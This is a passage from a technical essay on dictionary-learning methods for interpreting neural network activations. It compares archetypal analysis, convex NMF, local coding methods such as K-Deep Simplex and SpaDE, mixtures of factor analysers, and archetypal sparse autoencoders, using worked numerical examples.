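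Neither step can raise the error, but the alternation can get stuck in a local minimum. With two atoms for the Swiss heads, Cutler and Breiman got the same solution from all 1,000 random starts. Over 500 starts, 27% ended in a worse local minimum with three atoms, 51% with four and 73% with five. Their data sets were tiny, so they could run the fit many times and pick the best result. Dictionaries for neural networks have thousands of atoms, and repeating the fit hundreds of times is rarely practical.

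The atoms, or archetypes, usually end up at the edge of the data. If an archetype is strictly inside the data's convex hull, we can move it directly away from another archetype until it reaches the boundary. Its old position is then on the line between the two, so the new hull of archetypes contains the old one. No activation is further from the hull than before, so the error can't increase. Cutler and Breiman use this argument to prove that, for any number of archetypes from two up to the number of data points on the boundary, there is an optimal solution with all archetypes on the boundary. With only one archetype, the optimal solution is the mean of the data.

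K-means puts its atoms in the middle of clusters, so it gives different kinds of examples from archetypal analysis. On photographs of faces, Mørup and Hansen found that k-means produced anonymous, typical faces, while the archetypes were more distinctive. Cutler and Breiman wanted a few representative days for simulating ozone in Los Angeles, because the simulation took about as long to run as the weather it simulated. They computed three archetypes from 330 days of measurements, and one was a hot summer day with ozone at the 92nd percentile.

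But extreme examples may be errors or oddities, and Cutler and Breiman warn that the method can be sensitive to outliers. *Consistency of archetypal analysis (2020)* extends the boundary result from finite samples to distributions with bounded support. It proves consistency for distributions with unbounded support only for a modified version of the method. Unusual activations could therefore strongly influence a network's archetypes.

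"Edge of the data" may also mean less in a network layer than in a two-dimensional plot. Mørup and Hansen cite a formula in which the expected number of corners of the convex hull grows as log n raised to one less than the number of dimensions. With hundreds of dimensions, the formula gives a number larger than any realistic number of activations. This suggests that nearly every activation may be a corner, in which case being a corner would do little to distinguish it from the others.

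The double constraint makes the solution less arbitrary. Without constraints, an invertible matrix can change the atoms without changing the reconstruction. Alcacer and colleagues show that the matrix can do no more than reorder the archetypes when each archetype has one activation that contributes to it alone and another whose code uses only that archetype. These conditions force the matrix and its inverse to be non-negative, and since the matrix's rows also sum to one, it can only be a reordering.

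Large dictionaries cause a separate problem. With d coordinates, any point in the archetypes' hull can be expressed with at most d + 1 of them. If there are more than d + 1 archetypes, several codes can give the same reconstruction, and the one a researcher gets may depend on the optimiser. Dictionaries for neural networks normally have many more atoms than dimensions, so archetypal analysis would need an extra rule for choosing between codes.

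### Six activations and two atoms

A small example shows how far apart the methods can be. Take the activations

(2, 3), (1, 2), (3, 2), (2, −3), (1, −2), (3, −2)

The first three form an upper group, and the other three are its mirror image. The table below shows each method's best solution with two atoms. The codes are for the upper group, with the upper atom first.

| Method | Atoms | Code of (2, 3) | Code of (1, 2) | Code of (3, 2) | Total squared error |
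|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | (2, 2.33) and (2, −2.33) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 5.33 |
| Archetypal analysis | (2, 3) and (2, −3) | (1, 0) | (0.83, 0.17) | (0.83, 0.17) | 4 |
| Convex NMF | (1, 2) and (1, −2) | (1.75, 0.25) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

K-means averages each group, so all three upper activations have the same code.

Archetypal analysis reconstructs every activation as a point on the segment between its two atoms. If it starts from the k-means atoms, the first update moves the upper atom from a height of 2.33 to 2.58. The activations (1, 2) and (3, 2) are already reconstructed at the right height, so they hold the atom back, while (2, 3) is above the segment and pulls it up. Each further update brings the atom closer to (2, 3). The four activations beside the segment each keep an error of 1. No straight line fits these six activations with a total error below 4, so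 no other pair of archetypes can have a lower error. However, (1, 2) and (3, 2) have the same code, so they can't be distinguished by their codes.

Convex NMF allows codes of any size, so two atoms can reconstruct everything in the wedge between them. The widest wedge that anchored atoms can form has sides along (1, 2) and (1, −2). It contains all six activations, so the error is zero. For example, (3, 2) is twice the first atom plus the second. The three upper activations all have different codes. These atoms aren't in the middle of their groups, although Ding and colleagues expect convex NMF to find something like cluster centres. In their simulations the atoms almost always lay within the clusters, but the constraints don't require them to be central.

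Of the three results, centring changes only the one from convex NMF. Subtracting the mean, (2, 0), moves the k-means and archetypal atoms along with the data and leaves their codes and errors unchanged, because their weights sum to one. Convex NMF is affected because centring puts the origin in the middle of the data, and non-negative combinations of two atoms can cover at most half of the plane. With these six points, its error is then always above 2. A researcher using convex NMF therefore has to decide whether to centre the activations, and the decision can change the features.

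### What the weights tell us about an atom

In the convex NMF solution, the upper atom is made entirely from (1, 2), but the activation that uses it most is (3, 2), with a code of 2. The activations with the largest weights in W, which define an atom's direction, can therefore differ from those with the largest codes in Z, which use the atom most. For a free atom, only the examples from Z are available. The interpretation has more support if both sets of examples show the same concept, and the atom's name probably needs rechecking if they don't.

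A row of W may not be the only explanation of its atom, though. The upper k-means atom, (2, 2.33), is the equal average of the three upper activations. It is also eight-ninths of (2, 3) plus one-ninth of (2, −3), which is an activation from the lower group. Both rows of weights give the same atom, so the reconstruction error is the same too. For fixed codes, Cutler and Breiman prove under a mild condition that the best archetypes are unique, but they acknowledge that the weights that produce them might not be.

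An atom at a corner of the hull doesn't have this problem. The only way to make (2, 3) from these six activations is to put all the weight on the activation at that point. This is an advantage of archetypes over averages from the middle of the data, which can usually be built in many ways. A researcher should probably treat the examples in W for an interior atom as one possible account of where it came from, unless the method also favours, say, few or nearby activations.

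### The cost of one weight per activation

The obstacle to using these methods on a modern network is the size of W. With 100 million activations and 16,000 atoms, W has 1.6 trillion entries, which take up 6.4 terabytes at four bytes each. By comparison, a free dictionary of 16,000 atoms with 768 coordinates each has about 12 million entries.

Ding and colleagues' updates also need the matrix G, which has one entry for every pair of activations. For 100 million activations, G has 10¹⁶ entries and takes up 40 petabytes. Working only with inner products saves effort when there are few data points with many coordinates, but activation datasets have many points with comparatively few coordinates.

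Gradient methods avoid storing G. Mørup and Hansen use one for archetypal analysis that takes a small step down the gradient, sets negative weights to zero and rescales each row to sum to one. The gradient contains products such as ZᵀAAᵀ, and computing ZᵀA first avoids forming an n by n matrix. Each step then takes computation proportional to nkd. This shortcut doesn't work for Ding and colleagues' updates, which use the positive and negative entries of G separately.

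But even a gradient method has to learn W. A sparse autoencoder can update its dictionary after seeing a few thousand activations, whereas computing D = WA requires a pass through all the activations unless most of the weights are zero. Fel and colleagues consider it often infeasible to optimise W for more than 100 million activations, and their own method replaces the activations with 32,000 k-means averages.

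Another way to shrink W is to make each atom a single activation. Every row of W then has one 1 and zeros elsewhere, so storing k row numbers is enough. Clustering with this restriction is k-medoids, and the corresponding version of archetypal analysis is archetypoid analysis. This is the most literal form of anchoring, because each atom is an activation the network produced and gives the reader exactly one example to look at.

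Finding the best k activations is harder, however, because an algorithm can't adjust the weights gradually. The standard archetypoid algorithm tries swapping each chosen data point for each of the others and recomputes the codes every time. For 16,000 atoms and 100 million activations, one round would take about 1.6 trillion swaps.

Using a single activation as an atom also loses the benefit of averaging, which recovered f₁ from two mixtures in the earlier three-feature example. Unless the data contain pure samples, the atom includes the other features present in that input.

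## The case for local codes: rebuilding an activation from nearby points

While convex NMF and archetypal analysis restrict where atoms come from, local coding favours atoms close to the activation being rebuilt. This makes most sense if activations lie on curved surfaces. For example, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle.

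Suppose the circle has radius one and the days are evenly spaced, with Monday at (1, 0). Two perpendicular global directions reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, but Wednesday's code is (−0.22, 0.97), and neither number stands for a day. The two directions can also produce any other point in the plane, such as the centre, which isn't a day.

Now let the atoms be the seven days, and let each activation use only the two atoms nearest to it. Wednesday's code has a single 1, and a point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday gets 0.5 of each. The straight line between two neighbouring days runs slightly inside the circle, which causes an error of at most 0.10. Using 14 atoms halves the spacing and cuts the largest error to 0.025, about a quarter of what it was.

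Mathematicians call a smooth surface of this kind a manifold. Its intrinsic dimension m is the number of independent directions in which a point can move without leaving the manifold. A circle has m = 1, even if it bends through hundreds of dimensions of activation space.

### Local coordinate coding

Yu, Zhang and Gong (2009), in *Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding*, turned this idea into a method. They call the atoms "anchor points", although these don't have to be anchored atoms. For an activation a and atoms d₁ to dₖ, a practical version of the method chooses the code that minimises

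||a − Σ zⱼdⱼ||² + ρ Σ |zⱼ| ||dⱼ − a||²

where ρ sets the weight of the penalty. Each atom's penalty is the size of its code times its squared distance from the activation. Without the distances, this would be the ordinary sparsity penalty. The codes can have either sign, and in the theory they sum to one, so that moving the origin doesn't change the reconstruction.

The reason for penalising distance is a bound in Yu and Zhang (2009), *High Dimensional Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding*. Let f be a smooth function of the activation, such as some quantity that a later layer computes from it, and let â be the reconstruction. Then

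|f(a) − Σ zⱼf(dⱼ)| ≤ α||a − â|| + β Σ |zⱼ| ||dⱼ − â||²

The left side is the error from replacing f(a) with a weighted sum of f's values at the atoms. Here α limits how fast f can change, and β limits how fast its slope can change. For less smooth functions, the exponent lies between 1 and 2.

In the proof, moving from a to â changes f by at most α||a − â||, which gives the first term. Near â, f is approximately affine, and a weighted sum whose weights add up to one reproduces affine functions exactly. The remaining error comes from the curvature of f and grows with the squared distance from â to each atom.

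For example, take f(x) = x² and rebuild the point 2 as the average of 1 and 3. The average of f at these two atoms is 5, but f(2) is 4, so the error is 1. If the atoms are ten times closer to 2, at 1.9 and 2.1, the error is 0.01, which is a hundred times smaller.

Yu and Zhang wanted to predict labels, but the bound also matters for interpretability. If a researcher knows how the network responds at each atom, and the atoms are close to the activation, the weighted sum of those responses approximates the network's response to the activation. A perfect reconstruction from distant atoms gives no such guarantee. However, ReLU networks are not smooth everywhere, and near a kink the error may shrink only in proportion to the distance between the atoms and the activation.

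The number of atoms depends mainly on m, the manifold's dimension. Yu and Zhang prove that if N points are enough to put one within a distance ε of every part of a smoothly curved manifold, then (1 + m)N atoms are enough for an error proportional to ε². N grows like 1/εᵐ, so halving ε doubles the number of atoms for a circle, where m is 1, but multiplies it by about a thousand when m is 10.

They tested the method on a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions, with a nonlinear function defined on it. Each method coded the data with 128 atoms, and a linear regression trained on 500 labelled points predicted the function from the codes. The table shows the root mean squared error on 10,000 new points.

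| Atoms | Sparse coding | Local coordinate coding |
|---|---|---|
| 128 randomly sampled data points | 4.394 | 0.499 |
| Learned from 50,000 unlabelled points | 4.661 | 0.201 |

Local coding had more than double the error when its atoms were fixed to data points, but it was still far more accurate than sparse coding with learned atoms. Sparse coding often combined atoms from distant parts of the roll, whereas local coding used nearby atoms. Most of local coding's weights were positive, although nothing required them to be.

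A simpler method, averaging the labels of the nearest labelled points, did even better, with an error of 0.109. After Yu and Zhang added 253 dimensions of random noise, its error rose to 1.170, compared with 0.669 for local coding. This result is encouraging for network layers with hundreds of dimensions, but the underlying data still lay on a two-dimensional sheet.

### Using only the nearest atoms

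Even with the penalty, coding each activation requires optimising over all k atoms. A faster version, locality-constrained linear coding, first finds the s nearest atoms (s might be five) and sets every other code to zero. It then finds the weights, summing to one, that best reconstruct the activation from those s atoms.

This small problem has a direct solution. Let B be the matrix whose rows are dⱼ − a for the chosen atoms, and let C = BBᵀ. The code is the solution z of Cz = 1, where 1 is a vector of ones, rescaled to sum to one. If C has no inverse, adding a small positive number to each diagonal entry makes it invertible. The method must still compare the activation with every atom, but the system it solves has only s unknowns.

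The shortcut can make the code change abruptly as an activation moves, because one atom may drop out of the nearest s and another may enter. Some weights can also be negative when the chosen atoms all lie on one side of the activation.

### K-Deep Simplex

Tasissa, Tankala, Murphy and Ba's K-Deep Simplex (2023) rules out negative weights. Mueller, Murphy and Tasissa (2024), in *Locality Regularized Reconstruction*, study its coding problem:

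minimise ½||a − zD||² + ρ Σ zⱼ||dⱼ − a||², where z has no negative entries and sums to one

The allowed codes form the probability simplex. Archetypal analysis constrains its codes in the same way, but its atoms move outwards to enclose the data. In K-Deep Simplex, the distance penalty pulls each atom towards the activations that use it.

K-Deep Simplex learns its atoms and doesn't require them to be averages of data. But for fixed codes, setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives the best dictionary as

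D = (1 + 2ρ)(ZᵀZ + 2ρS)⁻¹ZᵀA

where S is a diagonal matrix of each atom's total code. This again has the form D = WA. The rows of W sum to one but can contain negative weights, so an atom can lie outside the convex hull of the data. As ρ grows, each atom approaches the average of the activations that use it, weighted by their codes, which is inside the hull. A strong locality penalty therefore has nearly the same effect as anchoring.

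### Which atoms the penalty selects

Mueller and colleagues connect the choice of atoms to the Delaunay triangulation. A triangulation of a fixed set of atoms in the plane divides their convex hull into triangles with atoms as corners. It is a Delaunay triangulation if the circle through the corners of each triangle has no atom inside it. In d dimensions, the triangles become simplices with d + 1 corners, and the circles become spheres.

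If an activation lies inside the hull, many sets of weights may reconstruct it exactly. The one with the lowest distance penalty uses only the corners of the Delaunay simplex that contains the activation. To see why, let c be the centre of the sphere through those corners and R its radius. For any weights that reproduce a exactly,

Σ zⱼ||dⱼ − a||² = Σ zⱼ||dⱼ − c||² − ||a − c||²

The last term is the same for all of them. The corners are at distance R from c and every other atom is farther away, so any weight on another atom raises the penalty.

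Take the atoms d₁ = (0, 0), d₂ = (4, 0), d₃ = (0, 4) and d₄ = (5, 5), and the activation (1, 1). The circle through the first three has its centre at (2, 2) and a squared radius of 8. The fourth is outside, at a squared distance of 18, so the triangle d₁d₂d₃ belongs to the triangulation. Two exact codes for the activation are:

| Code | Atoms used | Distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) | 3 | 0.5×2 + 0.25×10 + 0.25×10 = 6 |
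| (0.8, 0, 0, 0.2) | 2 | 0.8×2 + 0.2×32 = 8 |

Locality prefers the first code, although the second uses fewer atoms. So the most local code isn't always the sparsest.

In the full problem, which also allows reconstruction error, the best code for this activation is (0.5 + ρ, 0.25 − ρ/2, 0.25 − ρ/2, 0) as long as ρ is below 0.5. With ρ = 0.1, the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.8). From 0.5 upwards, only the nearest atom is left. Mueller and colleagues prove that the penalty selects the right simplex if

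ρ < (squared distance from a to the edge of its simplex) / C

where C is the difference between the largest and smallest squared distances from a to any atom. In the example, this limit is 1/30, well below the 0.5 at which the correct triangle stops appearing in full. They found the same in a test with ten random atoms in the plane, where ρ could generally be much larger than the theorem requires.

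For larger ρ, the code still has at most d + 1 non-zero entries, but they may belong to a different simplex. This is guaranteed when the atoms are in general position, meaning that they don't all lie in one flat subspace and no d + 2 of them lie on one sphere. The corners of a square fail this condition because all four lie on one circle. At the square's centre, either pair of opposite corners gives the same penalty, as does any mixture of the two pairs, so the code can use all four corners.

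An activation outside the hull can't be reconstructed exactly, but its reconstruction approaches the nearest point of the hull as ρ approaches zero. The activations (−2, 1) and (−5, 1) both end up at (0, 1) with the same code, three-quarters of d₁ and a quarter of d₃, so the code doesn't preserve their distances from the hull. When the nearest point is inside a single outer face, the code again has at most d + 1 non-zero entries for small enough ρ.

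For neural networks, d + 1 still means hundreds of atoms, and Carathéodory's theorem already guarantees an exact code with at most d + 1 atoms. The penalty adds a rule for choosing among the possible codes.

The rule also fails for the usual free dictionaries, whose atoms all have length one. Because the atoms lie on the unit sphere, every exact convex code for an activation a has the same penalty, 1 − ||a||². Anyone who adds this penalty to a standard sparse autoencoder has to let the atom lengths vary.

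### SpaDE: distances inside a sparse autoencoder

Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE with local codes called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder). Each atom has a prototype, a learned point in activation space. The encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to every prototype, multiplies each squared distance by −λ to get a score, and applies sparsemax to the scores. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold set so that the codes sum to one.

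With the four atoms above as prototypes and λ = 0.05, the activation (1, 1) has the scores −0.1, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.6. The threshold is −0.7 and the code is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0). This is close to the exact code, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), and computing it takes a single pass. A larger λ gives fewer active atoms, and at 0.125 or above only the nearest one remains active. The number of active atoms can vary between activations, unlike in a TopK autoencoder. SpaDE trains with the K-Deep Simplex penalty, which pulls active prototypes towards the data.

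The encoder affects which groups of activations a single atom can pick out. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that a ReLU atom is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't isolate a cluster surrounded by other clusters. A SpaDE atom is active in a region around its prototype, shaped by competition with the other prototypes.

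Hindupur and colleagues compared SpaDE with SAEs that use ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU that sets values below a learned threshold to zero. They scored atoms by F1, which is 1 only if an atom is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else.

The first test used clusters in two dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 for one that a line couldn't separate. SpaDE reached 1 for both, though it sometimes split a cluster into smaller ones. The second test used five clusters in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions from 6 to 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's intrinsic dimension. SpaDE adapted the number of active atoms to each cluster, and with one setting that number nearly matched the cluster's intrinsic dimension.

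The other two tests used real activations. One took them from a two-layer transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, where SpaDE's best atoms identified parts of speech with an F1 of 1. The other took them from DINOv2 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. SpaDE had the highest F1 scores across the classes and reached 1 for tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump.

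These tests suit local codes because each example belongs to only one concept, a limitation that Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. The DINOv2 dictionary also had just 200 atoms, fewer than the activations' 768 dimensions, so the test doesn't show how SpaDE would handle thousands of features that occur together.

The local methods treat atoms differently:

| Method | How it favours nearby atoms | Where the atoms come from |
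|---|---|---|
| Local coordinate coding | distance penalty | sampled data points or learned |
| Locality-constrained linear coding | uses only the s nearest | any existing dictionary |
| K-Deep Simplex | distance penalty, convex codes | learned |
| Delaunay analysis by Mueller and colleagues | distance penalty, convex codes | fixed in advance |
| SpaDE | distances in the encoder, convex codes | learned |

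### Local regions in language models

Local sparse coding seems to have rarely been applied directly to large language models. The closest work is *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), which applies a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s, to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The paper cites earlier evidence that activations in language models cluster by meaning and vary in relatively few directions within a neighbourhood.

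MFA divides activation space into overlapping regions, each with a centre and ten directions in which activations vary around it. For each activation, MFA computes the probability that it came from each region, and an offset within that region. It then reconstructs the activation by adding each region's offset to its centre and averaging the results, weighted by these probabilities. The centres start as k-means averages of real activations, but training can move them. Shafran and colleagues fitted up to 32,000 regions to 100 million activations.

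One region in Llama covered film genres, and its internal directions separated fantasy from sitcoms and spy stories. Another covered the word "National" in different contexts. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, but only 20% shared one with all three.

The researchers also measured how much of each reconstruction came from interpretable parts, weighting each part by its length. The average was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for SAEs. The comparison is rather uneven, since MFA needs only a centre and an offset while an SAE adds up many atoms. Human annotators judged the offsets by whether nearby activations shared a concept, while a language model judged the SAE atoms by whether an existing description fitted the text.

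A test on the MIB benchmark changed parts of an activation to see whether the model's answer changed as intended. On Gemma, using only the regions' centres barely changed accuracy for a city's continent, language and country, but cut it from 80% to 39% for a variable that tracks the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. A region's location therefore captured facts about cities, but the answer's position also required the variation inside regions. *Through the LENS* (2026) extends MFA to models that process both images and text.

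### Neighbours that share a whole mixture

The main objection to local codes is that averaging an activation's nearest neighbours doesn't separate its features. An activation is usually a sum of several features, and its nearest neighbours tend to contain nearly the same combination. For example, the nearest neighbours of an activation for a dog on grass tend to be activations for other dogs on grass.

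Covering every combination also takes far too many atoms. Suppose an activation is the sum of five points, each from an independent circle like the days of the week, with each circle in its own plane. A dictionary that handles the circles separately needs 5 × 7 = 35 atoms, while a local dictionary with the same spacing needs one for every combination, or 7⁵ = 16,807. With 20 circles, the local dictionary would need about 8 × 10¹⁶ atoms, far more than the number of activations anyone collects. Yu and Zhang's theorem doesn't solve this problem, because the intrinsic dimension of the sum is the number of circles.

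Advocates of local codes can reply that real inputs contain only a small share of the possible combinations. The evidence of low local dimension in language models supports this reply, but it doesn't establish how many combinations a dictionary has to cover.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection on artificial data. The researchers placed known shapes, such as circles, spheres and single directions, in a larger space, and made each data point by adding points from a few of them. A TopK autoencoder recovered about 53% of the variance in the shapes' contributions, and MFA recovered 38%. MFA assumes that each data point comes from a single region, so its probabilities sum to one. A data point that combines two shapes usually lies outside the set of points that MFA can reach by averaging the two regions.

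Adding the regions' contributions instead of averaging them raised MFA's score to 88%. This suggests that MFA had found the shapes reasonably well, and that most of the shortfall came from assuming one region at a time. However, the test data were built as sums, so the result shows what happens if the objection is right about neural networks, but not whether it is right.

### Sums of points on surfaces

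Both sides could be partly right if an activation is a sum of several parts, each lying on its own curved surface. For this case, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, built block-sparse featurizers, which group the atoms into blocks of b. The simplest version computes a code for every atom and keeps only the K blocks whose code vectors are longest. The codes inside a block can have either sign and need not be sparse. The active blocks indicate which concepts are present, and the codes inside each block give the position within that concept.

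On the artificial data, three versions of the method recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance. The other tests used image models. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has curve-detecting neurons that each respond to a narrow range of orientations. Each SAE atom also covers a narrow range, but a single block covered all the orientations as one connected loop.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun counted how many bits it takes to describe an activation of DINOv3, a newer image model, to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because the description only has to specify which blocks are active, not which individual atoms. Specifying ten active blocks out of 1,000, with three atoms each, takes about 78 bits, while specifying 30 of 3,000 separate atoms takes about 239. Describing the codes and the remaining error also takes bits,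 and in total blocks of two to four atoms gave the shortest descriptions. Even when blocks could have 16 dimensions, they used about three on average. The researchers don't expect blocks to suit every type of model.

Block-sparse featurizers have free atoms and are only partly local. A block finds the flat subspace that contains a surface, but its codes can describe any point in that subspace. For a circle, this includes the centre, as with the two global directions for the days of the week.

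A stricter combination would give each concept its own small set of archetypes and make its contribution a weighted average of them. The activation is then a sum of convex mixtures:

a ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … , where each zᵢ has no negative entries and sums to one

Attention, which moves information between tokens or image patches in a transformer, produces sums of this form. Each attention head takes a weighted average of vectors from different positions, with non-negative weights that sum to one, and the layer adds its heads' results.

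With many concepts, such sums need far fewer atoms than archetypal analysis. Suppose one concept varies between (0, 0) and (4, 0), and another between (0, 0) and (0, 2). Each concept has two archetypes, its endpoints, so the two concepts have four in total. Their sums fill a rectangle, and archetypal analysis also needs four archetypes, one for each corner. Ten such concepts in separate directions have only 20 archetypes in total, but their sums have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, and archetypal analysis needs an archetype for each.

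The individual archetypes are harder to tie to data, though. If you add a vector to all of one concept's archetypes and subtract it from all of another's, every sum stays the same, because each concept's weights add up to one. So we can learn from the activations how a concept's archetypes differ from one another, but not where they are. In the rectangle, we can tell that the first concept's archetypes differ by (4, 0), but not whether they are (0, 0) and (4, 0) or (1, 1) and (5, 1).

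## A compromise: sparse autoencoders with atoms tied to the data

Convex NMF builds every atom from activations, but its weight matrix needs a column for each activation, which makes the matrix too large for a modern network. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can handle that much data, but their atoms can end up anywhere in activation space. The archetypal SAE (A-SAE), which Fel and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, combines an SAE's encoder with a dictionary built from data.

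Part of the case for A-SAE comes from how gradient descent moves a free atom. Apart from a constant factor, one step changes the dictionary by

ZᵀA − ZᵀZD

ZᵀA adds up activations with non-negative weights, so it pulls atoms towards the data. ZᵀZD depends on the current atoms, which start at random, and Fel and colleagues suspect that it pushes atoms away from the data. But this term also usefully subtracts what the dictionary already explains, much as K-SVD does when it separates "dog" from "grass". Stopping this drift may therefore also make it harder for atoms to separate features.

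### A decoder made of averages

A-SAE keeps the SAE's encoder, which still computes sparse codes in one pass and can have any weights. Only the decoder changes, from a free dictionary to

D = WC

The rows of C are n′ reference points that stay fixed during training. Fel and colleagues use k-means centroids, the averages of clusters of activations. W is a k × n′ matrix with no negative entries, and each of its rows sums to one. Every atom is therefore a weighted average of centroids, so it lies in the convex hull of the data.

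Despite its name, A-SAE is closer to convex NMF than to archetypal analysis. Its codes are non-negative but don't have to sum to one, so its reconstructions can lie anywhere in the cone of the atoms. Unlike convex NMF, it builds its atoms from centroids instead of all the activations, and it computes its codes with an encoder instead of optimising each one separately.

### One training step

In the pseudocode, W starts as a k × n′ identity matrix, so atom 1 starts as centroid 1, atom 2 as centroid 2, and so on. If there are more centroids than atoms, the remaining centroids start with no weight.

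Before each reconstruction, the code sets negative weights to zero and divides each row of W by its sum. It then computes D and ZD, and gradient descent updates the encoder and W.

For example, let the centroids be the corners of the earlier triangle, P = (4, 1), Q = (1, 4) and R = (4, 4). The first row of W starts as (1, 0, 0), so the first atom is P. Suppose an update changes this row to (0.9, −0.1, 0.3). Setting the negative weight to zero gives (0.9, 0, 0.3), and dividing by the sum, 1.2, gives (0.75, 0, 0.25). The atom is now 0.75P + 0.25R = (4, 1.75).

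A weight of zero can become positive again, unlike in Ding and colleagues' multiplicative updates. This works in the detailed listing, which stores the rescaled weights in W before computing D. A shorter listing rescales a copy of W with gradient tracking switched off, so running it as written would never train W.

The constraint also changes how atoms move. Let g be the direction in which a free atom would move. With plain gradient descent, each centroid's weight changes in proportion to its inner product with g, so before the rescaling the atom moves along gCᵀC instead of g. This makes it move faster in directions where many centroids have large components.

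Every centroid with a positive inner product with g gains some weight, so one update can spread an atom over thousands of centroids. Dividing a row by its sum keeps small positive weights above zero, whereas the sparsemax rule used in SpaDE can set them to zero. In the example, sparsemax would give (0.8, 0, 0.2). A-SAE's procedure does not favour short lists of centroids, although they would make atoms easier to inspect.

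### Letting atoms leave the hull

Because centroids are averages, their hull is generally smaller than the hull of the activations. Perfect reconstruction would require the extreme points of the data, which Fel and colleagues consider intractable to find in so many dimensions. In the relaxed version, RA-SAE, they add a learned offset to each atom:

D = WC + Λ

Λ has one row per atom and starts at zero, and δ limits its size. The formula limits the squared norm of Λ to δ, but the pseudocode limits the norm of each row to δ. For a single atom, the two limits are the same at δ = 1, but at δ = 0.01 the formula allows the atom to move a distance of 0.1, ten times as far as the pseudocode does. Here, δ means the largest distance an atom can move, as in the pseudocode.

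If an offset is too long, the code shortens it to length δ without changing its direction. Suppose the atom at (4, 1.75) has an offset of (0.9, −1.2), which has length 1.5. With δ = 1, the offset becomes (0.6, −0.8) and the atom moves to (4.6, 0.95), outside the triangle.

How much δ = 1 loosens the constraint depends on the atom's length. An offset can turn an atom of length L by at most arcsin(δ/L), provided L is at least δ. If every coordinate has mean zero and variance one, a typical DINOv2 activation has length √768, or about 28. An offset of 1 can turn an atom of that length by up to about 2 degrees, and an atom of length 5 by almost 12 degrees. It can point an atom shorter than 1 in any direction. Averages of varied, centred activations tend to be short, so the constraint may be weakest for atoms that mix many different activations.

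In the public software, atoms can also leave the hull through a learnable multiplier, which is on by default according to the Kempner Institute's documentation, *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)*. A positive multiplier alone doesn't change any atom's direction, and the codes can compensate for the extra length.

### Choosing the reference points

Using centroids makes W small enough to train. For DINOv2, with 3,840 atoms and 32,000 centroids, W has 123 million entries. A free dictionary of the same size has 2.9 million, so A-SAE still trains about 42 times as many decoder parameters. The extra parameters don't give the decoder more freedom, because many different rows of W produce the same atom.

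Fel and colleagues compared k-means with four other ways of choosing C, using DINOv2 and no relaxation:

- local outlier factor, which compares each activation with its neighbours to find unusual ones
- isolation forests, which look for activations that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest
- a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the dense part of the data
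- the corners of the convex hull after projecting the activations onto ten principal components

K-means worked best of the five options, but this doesn't show that centroids are better than the true corners of the data, since a ten-dimensional projection misses activations that are extreme only in the other 758 dimensions. The Kempner Institute suggests sampled activations as an alternative to centroids, but the five options didn't include them. A simple random sample would have been a useful comparison.

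Averaging can make rare activations almost disappear. With 250 million activations and 32,000 centroids, the average cluster has about 7,800 members. If 100 of them contain something that the other 7,700 lack, the centroid moves only 1.3% of the way towards the rare group.

K-means could give the rare group its own centroid, but is unlikely to because the group is so small. Separating it lowers the total squared error by about 99 times the squared distance between its mean and the mean of the other 7,700. Splitting an ordinary cluster of the same total size in half lowers the error by 1,950 times the squared distance between the halves' means. For separating the rare group to lower the error as much, its mean has to be about 4.4 times as far from the mean of the rest of its cluster as the halves' means are from each other. RA-SAE can recover some of what the centroids lose, but only within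 a distance of δ.

Averaging also helps, as in the three-feature example, because it can cancel features that vary within a cluster, such as the backgrounds in a set of dog images.

### The experiments on image models

Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries for 50 epochs on ImageNet activations from five image models (DINOv2, SigLIP, ViT, ConvNeXt and ResNet50). DINOv2 produces 196 patch activations per image and ConvNeXt produces 49, so even ConvNeXt yields over 60 million across the data set. The researchers ran k-means on the entire data set to get the 32,000 centroids.

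The number of atoms depended on the test:

| Purpose | Number of atoms |
|---|---|
| Default setting | five times d: 3,840 for DINOv2 and 10,240 for ConvNeXt |
| Main comparison of methods on DINOv2 | 2,000 |
| Comparison with a classifier's class directions | 512 to about 32,000 |
| Separating known objects in collages | 9 to 20, one per object |
| Examples of individual DINOv2 concepts | 16,000 |

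In the main comparison, 90% of each code's entries were zero, so an activation could use about 200 atoms. That is several times the 20 to 80 atoms used in the language model experiments described earlier, so the results may not carry over to sparser codes.

RA-SAE used the TopK rule. Fel and colleagues compared it with free SAEs that used an ordinary sparsity penalty, TopK or JumpReLU, and with semi-NMF and convex NMF. They trained both NMF methods by gradient descent, accumulating gradients over several batches before each update, and used a penalty to make the codes sparse. These aren't Ding and colleagues' original algorithms, so a poor result for either method could come from the optimiser or the penalty rather than from the constraint on its atoms.

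Fel and colleagues state that they standardised each coordinate during preprocessing, but Brzozowski and Chung (*Ablating Archetypes*, 2026) found no centring or standardisation in the public notebook or software library. The original ImageNet experiments may have included this step, but anyone who runs the public code without adding it will build atoms from a different cone and may get different features.

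### What Fel and colleagues claim

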